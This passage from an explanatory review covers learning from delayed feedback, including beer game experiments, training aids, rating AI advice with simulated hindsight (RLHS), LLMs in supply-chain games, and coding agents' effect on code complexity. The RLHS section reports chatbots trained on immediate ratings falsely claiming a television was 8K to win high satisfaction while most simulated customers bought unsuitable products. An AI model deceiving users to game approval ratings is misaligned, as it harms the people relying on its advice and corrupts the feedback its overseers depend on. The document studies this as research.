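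In a second experiment, Fu and Gonzalez had 20 other people play the same games with a simpler display. It left out the other firms' stocks, costs and recent orders, and kept the player's own stock and backlog, the supply line, the wholesaler's orders and the demand at the retailer. The simpler display helped only in the early games. The first game cost an average of $218, compared with $372 in the first experiment, but the two groups' costs were level by about the tenth game, and in the twentieth they were $86 and $91.

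The two displays were used in separate experiments, so players were not randomly assigned to them. The paper also reports two different test values for the same comparison of costs. However, the fall in costs with practice was large and occurred in both experiments.

The benefit of removing information about other firms seems to contradict Croson and Donohue's finding that distributors and factories ordered more steadily when they could see everyone's stock. The results may differ because Croson and Donohue's participants had human teammates. A human wholesaler who is running out of beer may soon place a huge order, so seeing the wholesaler's stock gives useful warning. Fu and Gonzalez's computer wholesaler passed on demand regardless of its stock, so its stock level was only a distraction. Designers therefore have to understand how a system works before deciding which information to remove.

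### Remembering what worked

Martin, Gonzalez and Lebiere had earlier found evidence that people learn in the beer game, and they began to build a model of how this happens. In the model, people store particular cases and reuse the decisions that turned out well, without needing to work out the structure of the system.

Gonzalez and Quesada (2003), in *Learning in Dynamic Decision Making*, looked for signs of this in a simulated water purification plant. Players had to move water through 22 connected tanks before a series of deadlines. Only five pumps could run at once, and after each use a player had to wait ten simulated minutes before starting another pump. The researchers modeled the task on mail sorting at the United States Postal Service, with water representing mail and tanks representing sorting machines. In preliminary experiments, people moved about 76 percent of the water in time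 on their first run and leveled off at about 95 percent after more than 50 runs.

In the main experiment, 64 students ran the plant 18 times over three days. As they improved, their decisions became more alike from one run to the next. They started pumping out a tank at about the same time, with about the same amount of water in it. Players who decided more consistently tended to score higher, although consistency accounted for only about 18 percent of the differences in score between players. Gonzalez and Quesada take this as evidence that people improve by recognizing situations they have met before. But a player who has found a good plan has good reason to repeat it, so consistency may be a result of success as well as a cause.

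Learning from remembered examples could help players handle a delay they don't understand. Suppose a distributor remembers that ordering 20 cases with an empty storeroom and 28 cases on the way led to a glut. The distributor will order less the next time those numbers come up, even without a theory of supply lines. But if the delivery time doubles, the same order may no longer be too large, and relying on that memory could lead the distributor to order too little.

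This would explain why people often fail to transfer what they have learned. Gonzalez and Quesada cite a 1997 study by Gibson and colleagues in which learning transferred poorly even to a similar task. More varied practice may not be enough to solve this. In *Some Evidence for the Effectiveness of a Brief Error Management Training*, Hermida and Güss describe a 2015 experiment in which Kretzschmar and Süss trained students on five different simulations for up to seven hours and tested them on a sixth. The trained students learned more than a control group about how the sixth simulation worked, but they were no better at controlling it.

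In several experiments that Hsiao and Richardson reviewed, practice also made people better at controlling a system but no better at answering questions about it, as with Broadbent's transport task. Sanderson suspected in 1989 that people hadn't practiced enough, and extended the practice to a two-day session. Control and knowledge then improved together. Testing only control or only knowledge after an hour or two of practice can therefore give the wrong impression of what people have learned.

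What people carry from one task to the next may depend on how they categorize their experience. Gibson (2007), in *Learning and transfer in dynamic decision environments*, compared two models of learning with people's performance in a new but related bargaining task. The model in which people first form categories of evidence matched their performance more closely. On this view, a beer game player who has learned to treat "ordered but not delivered" as a separate category can use that in the next task, while a player who has learned that 20 cases is too many has nothing to transfer.

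### Results, rules and explanations

The title of Gibson's (2000) article *Feedback Delays* asks how people can learn not to buy another new car whenever they find the garage empty. The empty garage is accurate feedback, but the buyer forgets the car already on order, and inspecting the garage more closely will not correct that mistake.

In *Exploration of Outcome Feedback for Dynamic Decision Making*, Hsiao distinguishes outcome feedback from two other kinds of information a trainer can give. Cognitive feedback is information about the task, such as how its parts affect one another. Feedforward is a set of simple rules for making good decisions.

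Consider a software manager with ten programmers, each of whom completes 5 tasks a month. The manager hires five more. For three months the newcomers complete nothing, and training them takes up as much time as one experienced programmer has. Output drops from 50 tasks a month to 45, then rises to 75 in the fourth month. In the first month, the manager might hear any of these:

| Kind of information | What the manager hears |
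|---|---|
| Outcome feedback | The team completed 45 tasks this month, 5 fewer than last month. |
| Cognitive feedback | Five people are in training until the end of month 3, and they take up one experienced programmer's time. |
| Feedforward | Hire only if the project has at least four months left. |

From the result alone, the manager could easily conclude that hiring was a mistake. Hsiao points out that such results also lack a standard of comparison. A weather forecaster who predicted sunshine and sees rain learns what the forecast should have been. The software manager learns that the team completed 45 tasks, but not what a better decision would have been or how many tasks the team would have completed under it. Hsiao proposed testing whether beer game players would learn more if they also saw the costs and orders of the best competitor.

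*Alternative Conceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Environments* (Sengupta and Abdel-Hamid, 1993) compared the three kinds of information in an experiment with simulated software projects. Participants who got cognitive feedback did best, followed by those who got feedforward. Those who got only outcome feedback did poorly, and according to Hsiao and Richardson their decisions also fluctuated more. The cognitive feedback group took longer to decide and looked up more information, so part of its advantage may have come from extra thought the explanations prompted.

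In *Feedback in dynamic decision making*, a thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, Goodwin (1991) also found that cognitive feedback worked better than both alternatives in a simulated software project. Sengupta and Abdel-Hamid supervised the thesis, so it adds less support than an independent replication would.

Maxwell got a different result in 1995 with a simulated welfare system that had more than a hundred variables and required six decisions at a time. Decision rules helped participants more than training in the system's causal loops did. Hsiao and Richardson suggest this was because Maxwell's rules were more detailed, with different ones for different scenarios and goals. Across the experiments they reviewed, rules nearly always improved performance, while explanations of the task had mixed effects.

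Rules may still prepare people less well for change than understanding does. Suppose the software manager's next project uses a tool that takes six months to learn. With five months left, a manager following the rule would hire, but the newcomers would not complete any tasks before the deadline, and the team would lose 25 tasks by training them. A manager who understands why hiring lowers output at first can work out that the newcomers now need about eight months to make up for the loss. This case is invented, and the comparisons by Sengupta and Abdel-Hamid and by Maxwell don't show whether rules are worse when the task changes, because they measured how well people did at the task they had been helped with.

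How much a trainer explains about a delay also seems to matter. Participants in Brehmer's firefighting task and Heineken and colleagues' temperature-control task gained nothing from being told about a delay in advance. But Hsiao and Richardson report that when Berry and Broadbent (1988) and Wang (1994) explained how the delayed effects worked, participants controlled the system better and learned more about it. A fire chief who is told only that reports arrive two minutes late still has to work out what to do about it. An explanation could add that a fire grows by one square a minute, so the chief should plan for two more squares than the report shows.

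Telling people to find the pattern on their own can make them perform worse. Berry and Broadbent told some participants to search for the relationships that governed a simulated person's responses. The instruction helped when the person responded at once but made performance worse when the response was delayed, probably because participants looked for a link between each action and the result that came right after it.

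People can also learn from the commentary of someone who has mastered the task. In 1989, Stanley and colleagues gave novices transcripts of experienced players explaining their decisions, but only some of the transcripts helped. Those that covered a player's whole course of learning were more useful than those from a single block of trials. In another experiment, transcripts from a player's final block helped, and Hsiao and Richardson think this is because the players had a relatively complete understanding by then. Hearing an expert's reasons may help more than seeing the correct answers, since Brehmer and Elg's students saw the correct solution after every wrong order and still fell well short of mastering the time constants.

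### Graphs, tables and thinking aloud

In *The effects of feedback format on dynamic decision making*, Atkins, Wood and Rutgers tested whether graphs help people by letting them picture how a system develops. Participants did an inventory task, and some saw their results as graphs while others saw them as tables. The graph group performed better, but the table group showed stronger signs of learning. Neither format enabled people to cope with the features that made the task complex.

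The two findings may be connected because people who start with a clearer display have less room to improve, as happened with Fu and Gonzalez's simplified screen. The tables may also have taught people more by making them work harder to see what was going on. Telling these explanations apart would require a later test in which both groups use the same display.

Requiring people to explain their decisions aloud is another way to make them work harder. Berry and Broadbent found in 1984 that this helped only people who had received instructions about the task beforehand. Those without instructions tended to talk in generalities. McGeorge and Burton suspected that Berry and Broadbent's participants had gained little from talking because they already had graphs. When McGeorge and Burton repeated the experiment in 1989, showing participants only numbers, thinking aloud improved performance. Stanley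 and colleagues also found a benefit when they extended practice from 40 trials to 200.

These results raise a small doubt about Fu and Gonzalez's experiment, since half of their players thought aloud in three of the 20 games. The second experiment followed the same procedure, so it can't show how much thinking aloud contributed. The same training without it may have a weaker effect.

### Ten minutes on common errors

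Most of the training described so far concerns one particular system. Hermida and Güss tried general advice instead. In a session of about ten minutes, an experimenter read through a list of 16 common errors with each participant, such as setting no clear goals, ignoring how a situation will develop and failing to reflect when things are going well. The control group got the list only after finishing.

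The researchers tested the same list with two different simulations. In ChocoFine, 76 students each ran a chocolate company for 12 simulated months. The simulation had over a thousand variables and no time pressure within a month. Trained students finished with an average of $1.27 million, compared with $0.96 million for untrained students, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.08). In WinFire, 99 students fought forest fires for ten minutes with trucks and helicopters. The median trained student saved 97 percent of the area, compared with 84 percent for the median untrained student (p < 0.001).

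The fire result is impressive for such a short session, but there is little evidence that the training improved people's understanding of delays. After the game, participants marked the errors they thought they had made. The trained group did not report significantly fewer errors of prediction in either simulation. This category includes neglecting how a situation develops over time.

The trained fire commanders changed their commands more often in the first minute. Hermida and Güss add that they hesitated less, but the score they used rises with both too little and too much activity, so it can't show this. The training may mainly have made people more active. That helps in a simulated fire, where extra effort does little harm, but a more active beer game player might order too much sooner. The trained students had also spent ten more minutes with an experimenter before they started, so researchers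 would have to give the control group a different ten-minute talk to find out whether the list itself helped.

### Years in minutes

Practice requires repetition, and a plant manager who waits two years for each result gets little of it. A simulator can shorten the wait. In Gonzalez and Quesada's simulated plant, eight hours passed in eight minutes, so the ten-minute wait between pumps lasted ten seconds. Fu and Gonzalez's players went through 20 simulated years of ordering. Experiments in which people rate AI advice have also used simulated outcomes to show them consequences in advance.

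In 1993, Bakken tested the effect of speed using simulated markets that went through booms and slumps at different rates. People performed better when the cycles came faster. But there was only marginal evidence that they learned more about the system, so the faster version may just have been easier to control.

Compressing time also removes part of the difficulty. People can easily remember the action that caused a result when they wait ten seconds for it, but over ten months they will have taken many other actions, forgotten some of them and perhaps changed jobs. A simulator can teach people that the benefits of maintenance come late, but it gives them no practice in holding on to that belief through months of bad figures.

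In the best field cases, that lesson alone seems to have been useful. Managers at the Lima refinery kept their maintenance program going when costs rose, as they had already seen happen in Du Pont's game. They needed only to recognize that one pattern, not to become skilled players, and the real refinery behaved enough like the game for them to recognize it.

Sterman has warned against using simulators without reflection. Someone who keeps changing settings until the score goes up may find a good setting without learning why it works. The remedy is to have people predict the result of each decision before making it, then discuss why the prediction was right or wrong. O'Neill, Keith and colleagues (2026), in *How Do We Learn from System Dynamics Models?*, conclude that experimenting with a model is not enough by itself. How much people learn depends heavily on the design of the lesson, including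 whether the model becomes more complex in stages, whether people can see its structure and whether someone guides the discussion afterward.

### How researchers have measured learning

O'Neill and colleagues started with 54 candidate studies of learning from models and analyzed 32 of them, all published between 2010 and 2024. They left out studies that used a model only as a research instrument, and papers they could not obtain in full. The 32 studies used four kinds of evidence that people had learned, and some used more than one:

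| Evidence of learning | Studies |
|---|---|
| Participants' diagrams of causes and effects, usually scored against an expert's | 13 |
| Participants' reasoning about how a system will behave, as in the department store problem | 13 |
| Results in a simulated task | 8 |
| Agreement within a group about how a system works | 5 |

These measures aren't interchangeable. A person may draw an accurate diagram of a supply chain and still order too much, or may order well after memorizing an order quantity that works. Agreement is the most ambiguous measure, since a group can agree because everyone understands the system or because nobody wants to argue. People may not need to understand the whole system, though. O'Neill and colleagues cite work by Gary and Wood, who found that accurately understanding a system's most important dynamics was enough for good decisions.

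All eight studies that measured results in a task were laboratory experiments. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that the field has no evidence from real settings that working with a model improves people's decisions. The Du Pont and Lima cases, which are older than the reviewed studies, suggest that it can, but they lacked random assignment. Because one person coded the studies, some of the counts could be disputed, but only large errors would change the overall pattern.

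Most of the studies also tested people within minutes or hours of the training, so they provide little evidence about whether the learning lasts or transfers. Researchers could easily test transfer by changing the delay in the earlier beer example. A manager who sells 8 cases a week and waits three weeks for delivery should have 16 cases on order before placing a new order, or 40 if delivery takes six weeks. Researchers could train people on the three-week version and tell them a month later that delivery now takes six weeks. Those who had learned to keep about 16 cases on order would run short, while those who had understood the supply line would increase that number.

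Few experiments of any kind have repeated one another closely. Hsiao and Richardson counted 153 tests of 60 hypotheses in the older literature, or fewer than three tests for each. The support for most aids is therefore thin, even where the results are encouraging:

| Aid | Delay problem it addresses | Strength of evidence | Transfer to a changed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated practice | Too few chances to connect actions with late results | Strong for the practiced task. Costs fell by three-quarters in Fu and Gonzalez's beer games. | Often poor, even after practice on several simulations |
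| Display limited to relevant information | Overlooking the supply line | Limited. One comparison between separate experiments, and the advantage was gone by about game 10. | Not tested |
| Graphs instead of tables | Difficulty seeing how a system develops | Mixed. Better performance but weaker signs of learning. | Not established |
| Advance notice of a delay | Not knowing that results will be late | No benefit in the fire and temperature tasks | No gain to transfer |
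| Explanation of how the task or its delays work | Misreading late results | Moderate. Good results in several experiments, none in others. | Plausible but largely untested |
| Decision rules | Not knowing how to respond to a delay | Fairly strong for performance | Doubtful if the delay changes |
| An expert's commentary | Not knowing which actions mattered | Limited. Only some transcripts helped. | Not established |
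| Ten-minute list of errors | Ignoring later developments | Clear gain in a fire simulation, uncertain in a business simulation, with no sign of better prediction | The same list was used for two tasks, but nobody was tested on a second one |
| Simulator that compresses time | Waiting months or years for each result | Good within the simulator. Field cases are encouraging but lack random assignment. | Suggestive at Du Pont and Lima, otherwise largely untested |

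## Rating AI advice before and after its consequences are known

Developers train AI systems partly on human ratings given before anyone knows the real consequences of the systems' advice. Simulated consequences could therefore also help the people who rate these systems.

Developers usually train language models on human ratings through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People read two answers from a language model and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, and then adjust the language model so that its answers get high predicted scores. Many of the answers are advice, whose value depends on what happens when someone follows it. A traveler who rates an itinerary at the end of the conversation doesn't yet know whether they will miss a connecting train. Their rating is therefore a forecast, and much of the information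 they base it on comes from the answer itself.

### The television that might not be 8K

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, distinguish two ways to value a conversation. Both start from the benefit U that a user gets afterward:

U = Σ γ^t · r(s_t, a_t)

Here s_t is the state of the world at time t, a_t is the user's action, r is the benefit at that moment, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later benefits count for less. The foresight value is the U a user expects, given what they believe after the conversation. The hindsight value is the U that a separate model of the world predicts. An answer can raise the foresight value by helping the user or just by making them more optimistic.

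In one test conversation, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and wants to pay as little as possible. The chatbot has the details of three televisions, but the customer has to ask it for them. Liang and colleagues score a purchase as −1 if the product lacks the required feature. Otherwise, the score is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Buying nothing scores 0.

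| Television | Price | Resolution | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,860 | 8K | 0.77 |
| B | $1,010 | Not specified | −1 if it isn't 8K |
| C | $1,438 | 8K | 1 |

A chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the customer that television B had 8K resolution and was the cheapest choice, and the customer bought it. An honest chatbot would have recommended C, which costs $428 more. Someone comparing the two conversations before the television arrives would probably prefer the one containing false information.

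The researchers' remedy, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), adds a simulated outcome before the rating. A simulated customer talks to the chatbots of two stores and decides what to buy. A language model acting as the world model then simulates what happens, such as whether the television turns out to be 8K. After seeing the outcome, the customer chooses the better store, and training proceeds as usual. Customers learn only about the product they bought in the partial hindsight version, but get the full information in the oracle hindsight version.

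The researchers keep the chatbot's claims out of the world model's prediction. A false claim about 8K can still persuade a customer to buy B, but it can't improve the picture on the simulated television. They argue that even an inaccurate world model therefore gives a chatbot no incentive to distort the outcome. But the chatbot's advice can still be wrong. If the world model wrongly treats every television with an unspecified resolution as 8K, training will reward the chatbot for recommending B.

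### How far ahead a rater has to look

Liang and colleagues also prove that ratings get closer to the ideal as raters see further ahead. If a rater sees N periods of consequences, the probability that they prefer the first of two outcomes lies within the range

σ(β · (R₁ − R₂ ± e)), where e = γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ).

R₁ and R₂ are the total benefits of the two outcomes, and r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest possible benefits in one period. β measures how reliably the rater picks the better outcome, and the function σ turns any number into a probability. The error e comes from consequences the rater doesn't see, and shrinks as N grows.

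How fast the error shrinks depends on the discount factor, γ. After N periods, the error is γ^(N+1) times the largest possible difference between two outcomes. With γ = 0.9, it is 31 percent of that difference after ten periods and about 0.5 percent after fifty. With γ = 0.99, it is still 90 percent after ten periods and 60 percent after fifty. The theorem is therefore most reassuring when distant consequences hardly matter. It also assumes that raters choose according to this formula, and it does not account for errors in the simulation.

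Raters can misjudge an order if they don't look far enough ahead, as the earlier beer example shows. In week 3, the manager who ignored the supply line ordered 20 cases. A rater who saw only the next two weeks would find 12 cases in stock in week 5, which was the target, and would probably approve. But the order doesn't arrive until week 6, and by week 7 the stock has reached 32 cases. Until the dead time has passed, the rater sees the effects of earlier orders and may credit them to this one.

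### Satisfied customers, wrong products

Liang and colleagues tested their method on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. The chatbots were two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers and simulated the outcomes. For each kind of advice, they trained the chatbots on 10,000 comparisons. They compared two main training methods. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) generates new answers during training and scores them with a reward model, while direct preference optimization (DPO) learns directly from a fixed set of comparisons.

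These are the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, with both measures on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Training method | Ratings used in training | Satisfaction | Actual benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | With partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | With partial hindsight from a weaker world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | With partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

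An average benefit of −0.71 means that at least 71 percent of the simulated customers bought something without the feature they needed, since that is the only result that scores below zero. A company that compared chatbots only on satisfaction would have chosen this one. Hindsight improved the advice considerably, but the average benefit of 0.18 was still far below the maximum of 1.

Both kinds of training used only shopping conversations, but the effects extended beyond shopping. On a set of tests for invented facts, Llama-3-8B scored an average of 0.44 before this training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

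The weaker world model was the chatbot's own Llama-2-7B. Using it reduced the benefit by a third, but the result stayed positive, so the method can tolerate some error. But this was an easy test, because the world model had to predict only one consequence of one purchase. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query may not be enough when consequences unfold over many stages.

Two hundred people then shopped with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B, both trained with DPO. They rated the chatbot once after deciding and again after buyers learned whether their product met the requirement. Buyers could then keep or return it.

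| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First satisfaction rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second satisfaction rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their purchase | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots differed by about 0.8 standard deviations, a large difference, in both the second rating and actual benefit. Their first ratings were almost identical and so did not indicate which chatbot was better.

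This is strong evidence that people can be misled about a product and change their minds when they learn the truth, but weaker evidence about delayed consequences. Participants had no money at stake, shopped for a feature the researchers had chosen, and finished in about five minutes. Nobody had to remember a decision for months or separate its effects from those of other decisions. The ratings used in training also came from Llama-3.1-70B, not from these participants. In a separate check, the model's preference matched that of most human participants in all ten scenarios.

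Partial hindsight also leaves out what would have happened if the customer had chosen differently. In one case, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, one for $950 and one for $770. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight described the $950 model as the only suitable one, and the customer bought it. The racks do adjust, so the outcome doesn't show that the customer could have saved $180. Hsiao made the same objection to outcome feedback.

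Hindsight can also mislead raters when harm is rare. Suppose some advice saves a user $10 in 99 cases out of 100 and costs $5,000 in the other. Users who follow it lose about $40 on average, yet 99 of 100 raters will be pleased with it even knowing their outcome. If raters can only say which of two answers they prefer, the unlucky rater's vote counts no more than any other, despite the much larger loss.

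### Language models in the beer game

A world model that simulates the effects of business advice would have to account for delays and accumulation. Tests in which language models play the beer game offer indirect evidence of whether they can do this. Playing well and predicting well are different skills, but a model that fails to account for goods on order when playing may also do so when predicting.

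Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, put copies of the same model in all four positions. Each combination played 30 identical games of 25 weeks:

| Model | Average cost | Highest cost | Standard deviation as a share of average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
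| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B, trained on delayed costs | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

More than 100 Georgia Tech students had played under the same conditions. According to the researchers, GPT-5 mini's costs were 33 percent lower than the students', and untrained Qwen-3 4B's were 77 percent lower. These percentages are only approximate, because they imply different student averages, about 5,900 and 6,900. Older models without step-by-step reasoning had costs roughly twice the students'.

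Some language models can beat novices on average, but the average doesn't show how erratic they are. Even when customers bought 4 cases every week, the models' orders differed from one game to the next, and the differences increased over time and further up the supply chain. Orders from Croson and colleagues' human teams also fluctuated under constant demand.

Long and colleagues tried to steady the orders by asking Qwen-3 4B for each decision 10 or 100 times and taking the most common answer. This didn't help, and they conclude that the problem comes from systematic errors, such as overreacting to backlogs and neglecting beer on order. Sterman found the same errors in people. If a world model also makes systematic errors, showing raters its most common prediction from repeated runs won't correct them.

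Training on delayed costs did help. The researchers scored each order by the costs that followed from that week to the end of the game:

score in week t = −(c_t + c_(t+1) + … + c_T)

Here c is the weekly cost at the player's own position and T is the last week. This worked better than giving every order in a game the same score. The model was trained on random demand and still did well on a new pattern, in which customer orders rose from 4 cases to 8.

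This is hindsight feedback under nearly ideal conditions, because the simulator calculates every consequence exactly. Even so, extreme orders continued when the researchers trained a separate model for each position on its own costs. The successful version learned from all four positions.

Two other tests suggest that the results depend heavily on the setup. In *EnterpriseBench*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) had a language model run the retailer while fixed rules ran the other firms, and tried nine ways of organizing the model's work. When several copies of DeepSeek-V3 discussed each decision, the total cost was 19,400, the lowest of the nine. With GPT-4.1, the same method led to a total cost of 54,700, the highest. Asking DeepSeek-V3 to criticize and revise its own answers raised its costs from 25,400 to 46,700. There were no human players for comparison, so these figures can't show whether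 the models did worse than people.

*AIM-Bench* (2025) also found that, with many models, orders swung more than demand, and that sharing information reduced the swings. But Long and colleagues found that showing models the beer on order helped little and often made the swings worse. By contrast, *LLMs for Supply Chain Management* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model specialized in the field passed beer game tests at an expert level.

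Language models do well on accumulation problems except when they have to draw. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Graduate-Level System Dynamics Exams*, Çetiner, Yücel and Barlas gave three models the midterm and final exams that 28 graduate students had taken. ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 scored above the class average on both exams, and DeepSeek scored above it on one and below it on the other. But on a question about sketching a stock from its flows and the flows from a stock, the models scored 80, 60 and 13 percent, while students averaged 91.

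The models mostly described the graph in words, which the instructor did not accept as a full answer even though the descriptions usually made sense. Fischer found a similar gap between people's words and drawings. However, the format can't fully explain DeepSeek's 13 percent, since the other two models also answered in words.

Most of the models in these studies are small or no longer current, so their failures don't show the limits of the best models. The studies also measured models' own decisions or exam answers, whereas a world model for rating advice must predict what happens after someone else's decision, including how that person reacts. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) comes closer by using language models in place of the players in Croson and Donohue's experiment. As its title suggests, models may predict the effect of a change without reproducing the range of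 human behavior. That range matters because one impulsive player in a supply chain can raise everyone's costs.

### Asking again two days later

Developers could avoid simulation by waiting for the real consequences. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that prompts people to rate a chatbot conversation twice. It first prompts them right after a conversation on one of nine topics, such as shopping, travel or homework. It prompts them again when they open an email on the same topic that shares enough words with the conversation.

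Eight people used the extension for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, and participants rated 71 of them a second time, on average 44 hours after the first. These are the ratings they changed:

| | Raised | Lowered | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 8 | 32 | 0.045 |
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | above 0.1 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | 0.083 |

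Opinions became less favorable on all five measures, but the evidence is weak. If opinions had not changed, five independent tests would still produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 23 percent of the time. All the ratings came from the same eight people, and most of the recorded conversations were about homework.

Participants' reasons are more informative than the averages. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned from one of them that it no longer applied. Another followed a recipe that had looked useful, found it confusing and ended up with less food than expected (though this conversation was not among those rated). A third read several research papers and raised the rating. The recipe had to be tried before its faults appeared, but the policy and the research question could have been checked before the first rating. Checking advice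 immediately may therefore provide some of the benefit of waiting.

The study also can't show how often consequences changed people's minds. An email about travel does not prove that someone took the chatbot's advice, or that the advice made the trip go well or badly. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that some revisions may reflect hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known.

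Larger studies have followed users for longer, but they measured other outcomes instead of asking people to reconsider particular advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 people in the United Kingdom. Of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75 percent later said they had followed its advice. The researchers asked about well-being right after the conversation and again two weeks later, and found that the advice did not improve it (Popular Science, *Stop asking AI for life advice*).

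Short-term and long-term effects also differed in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). Users' mood was 2.5 percentage points better with an AI that sought a relationship with them than with one that avoided it. This benefit faded over repeated sessions and brought no lasting improvement in well-being. Some effects may also occur outside the conversation. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a trial that assigned 1,400 American adults to different kinds of AI or to none. Those with an AI had 12 advice sessions over three weeks, and the researchers also tracked satisfaction with other people. Ratings of the chatbot's answers alone would be unlikely to reveal that a friendship had become less rewarding.

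Ratings can also change because people get used to a chatbot. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with an AI every day for five days. How competent and useful participants found it, and how close they felt to it, depended more on repeated use than on whether it knew anything about them. Users could rate earlier advice differently the second time for the same reason, even if they never followed it. Researchers could separate the effect of familiarity from that of acting on the advice by randomly assigning users to give the second rating before or after they act.

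## AI agents in codebases and on live websites

An AI agent changes files, runs programs and fills in forms itself, whereas a chatbot's bad advice does no harm until someone follows it. The person in charge may accept the agent's work, or not object to it, long before the effects appear. Researchers have measured such effects in open-source software, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has described some on live websites.

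### Two fast months

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent that can edit many files and run commands while a developer supervises. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) examined what happened to open-source projects after they adopted Cursor. The researchers searched GitHub, a website where developers share code, for the configuration files that direct Cursor's agent, and dated each project's adoption from the first such file. They found 806 projects with at least ten stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark), most of which had adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025.

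For comparison, they chose 1,380 projects that never visibly adopted Cursor but used the same main programming language and had developed similarly beforehand. They then compared how much each group changed. Suppose adopters go from 1,000 new lines of code a month to 1,500, while similar projects go from 1,000 to 1,200. Adoption then accounts for a 25 percent increase (1,500/1,200), because the other projects also grew. This assumes that the two groups would have kept developing alike without Cursor. Their trends before adoption were compatible with that assumption, but adoption was not randomly assigned.

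These are the average changes after adoption:

| Monthly measure | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Commits (sets of saved changes) | +3%, could be due to chance |
| Lines of code added | +29% |
| Warnings from an automatic code checker | +30% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7%, could be due to chance |
| Code complexity, a score for how hard the code is to follow | +42% |

The gain in lines added was brief, which the average does not show. In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines as expected. Commits rose by 55 percent in the first month and 14.5 percent in the second. After two months, neither measure was clearly above its expected level, but the extra warnings and complexity remained.

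A person reviewing the changes one at a time could easily have missed this. He and colleagues cite a study in which projects accepted 83.8 percent of 567 sets of changes that developers had made with Claude Code, another coding agent. Each accepted set may have deserved approval and still made the code slightly more complex.

### When cleanup doesn't keep up

Complexity is a stock. New code adds to it, and developers drain it when they simplify or delete old code. He and colleagues estimated how the stock affects later work. In their model, if everything else stays the same, the number of lines a project adds next month is proportional to

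C^(−0.718),

where C is the complexity of its code this month. If complexity doubles, output falls to 61 percent of its previous level, a loss of 39 percent. (He and colleagues give the loss as 64.5 percent, but that is the increase a project would need to get from 61 percent back to 100.)

Suppose a team writes 100 units of code a month, which adds 10 points of complexity, and removes 10 points by simplifying old code. Complexity stays at 100. The team then gets an agent that makes it 50 percent faster at any given level of complexity, but it doesn't do any more simplifying than before. With the exponent from He and colleagues' model, the first year looks like this:

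| Month | Code written | Complexity added | Complexity removed | Complexity at the end of the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10.0 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 | 150 | 15.0 | 10 | 105 |
| 2 | 145 | 14.5 | 10 | 109 |
| 3 | 141 | 14.1 | 10 | 114 |
| 6 | 131 | 13.1 | 10 | 124 |
| 12 | 120 | 12.0 | 10 | 138 |

Output keeps falling toward 100, the level at which the team adds only as much complexity as it removes. By then complexity is about 176, and the team needs the agent to work as fast as it did without one. If the team had also increased its simplifying by 50%, complexity would have stayed at 100 and output at 150, minus the output lost to the extra cleanup. The amount of complexity added falls every month after the first, so a manager who makes the correlation error will think the code is getting simpler.

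### Other reasons for the slowdown

The team in this example is still 20 percent ahead after a year, whereas the real projects lost their gain within two months, so accumulation can't be the whole explanation. According to He and colleagues' model, a 42 percent rise in complexity would reduce output by about 22 percent. Complexity would have to more than quadruple to cancel the benefit of Cursor completely.

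He and colleagues suspect that many developers tried Cursor enthusiastically, became frustrated, and then used it less or gave it up. Output remained higher in months when developers changed Cursor's configuration files, and so were presumably still using it. This fits their explanation, but developers may also be more likely to edit those files when they are already busy with the project.

The additional warnings also have more than one cause. Larger programs produce more warnings, whoever writes them. In their second model, He and colleagues controlled for the size and growth of the code and found that adopting Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, though it still raised complexity by about 9 percent. A reviewer who blamed the agent for every new warning would be overlooking how much code the team had asked for.

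The configuration files show that somebody set up Cursor, but not how much anyone used it. Some projects in both groups probably used other AI tools. The effects on warnings and complexity were stronger in projects where the people who had edited the configuration files also made at least 80 percent of the commits, which makes it more likely that Cursor caused them. However, the results come from open-source projects and the agents of 2024 and 2025. A company that requires thorough reviews might accumulate less complexity, and newer agents may write simpler code.

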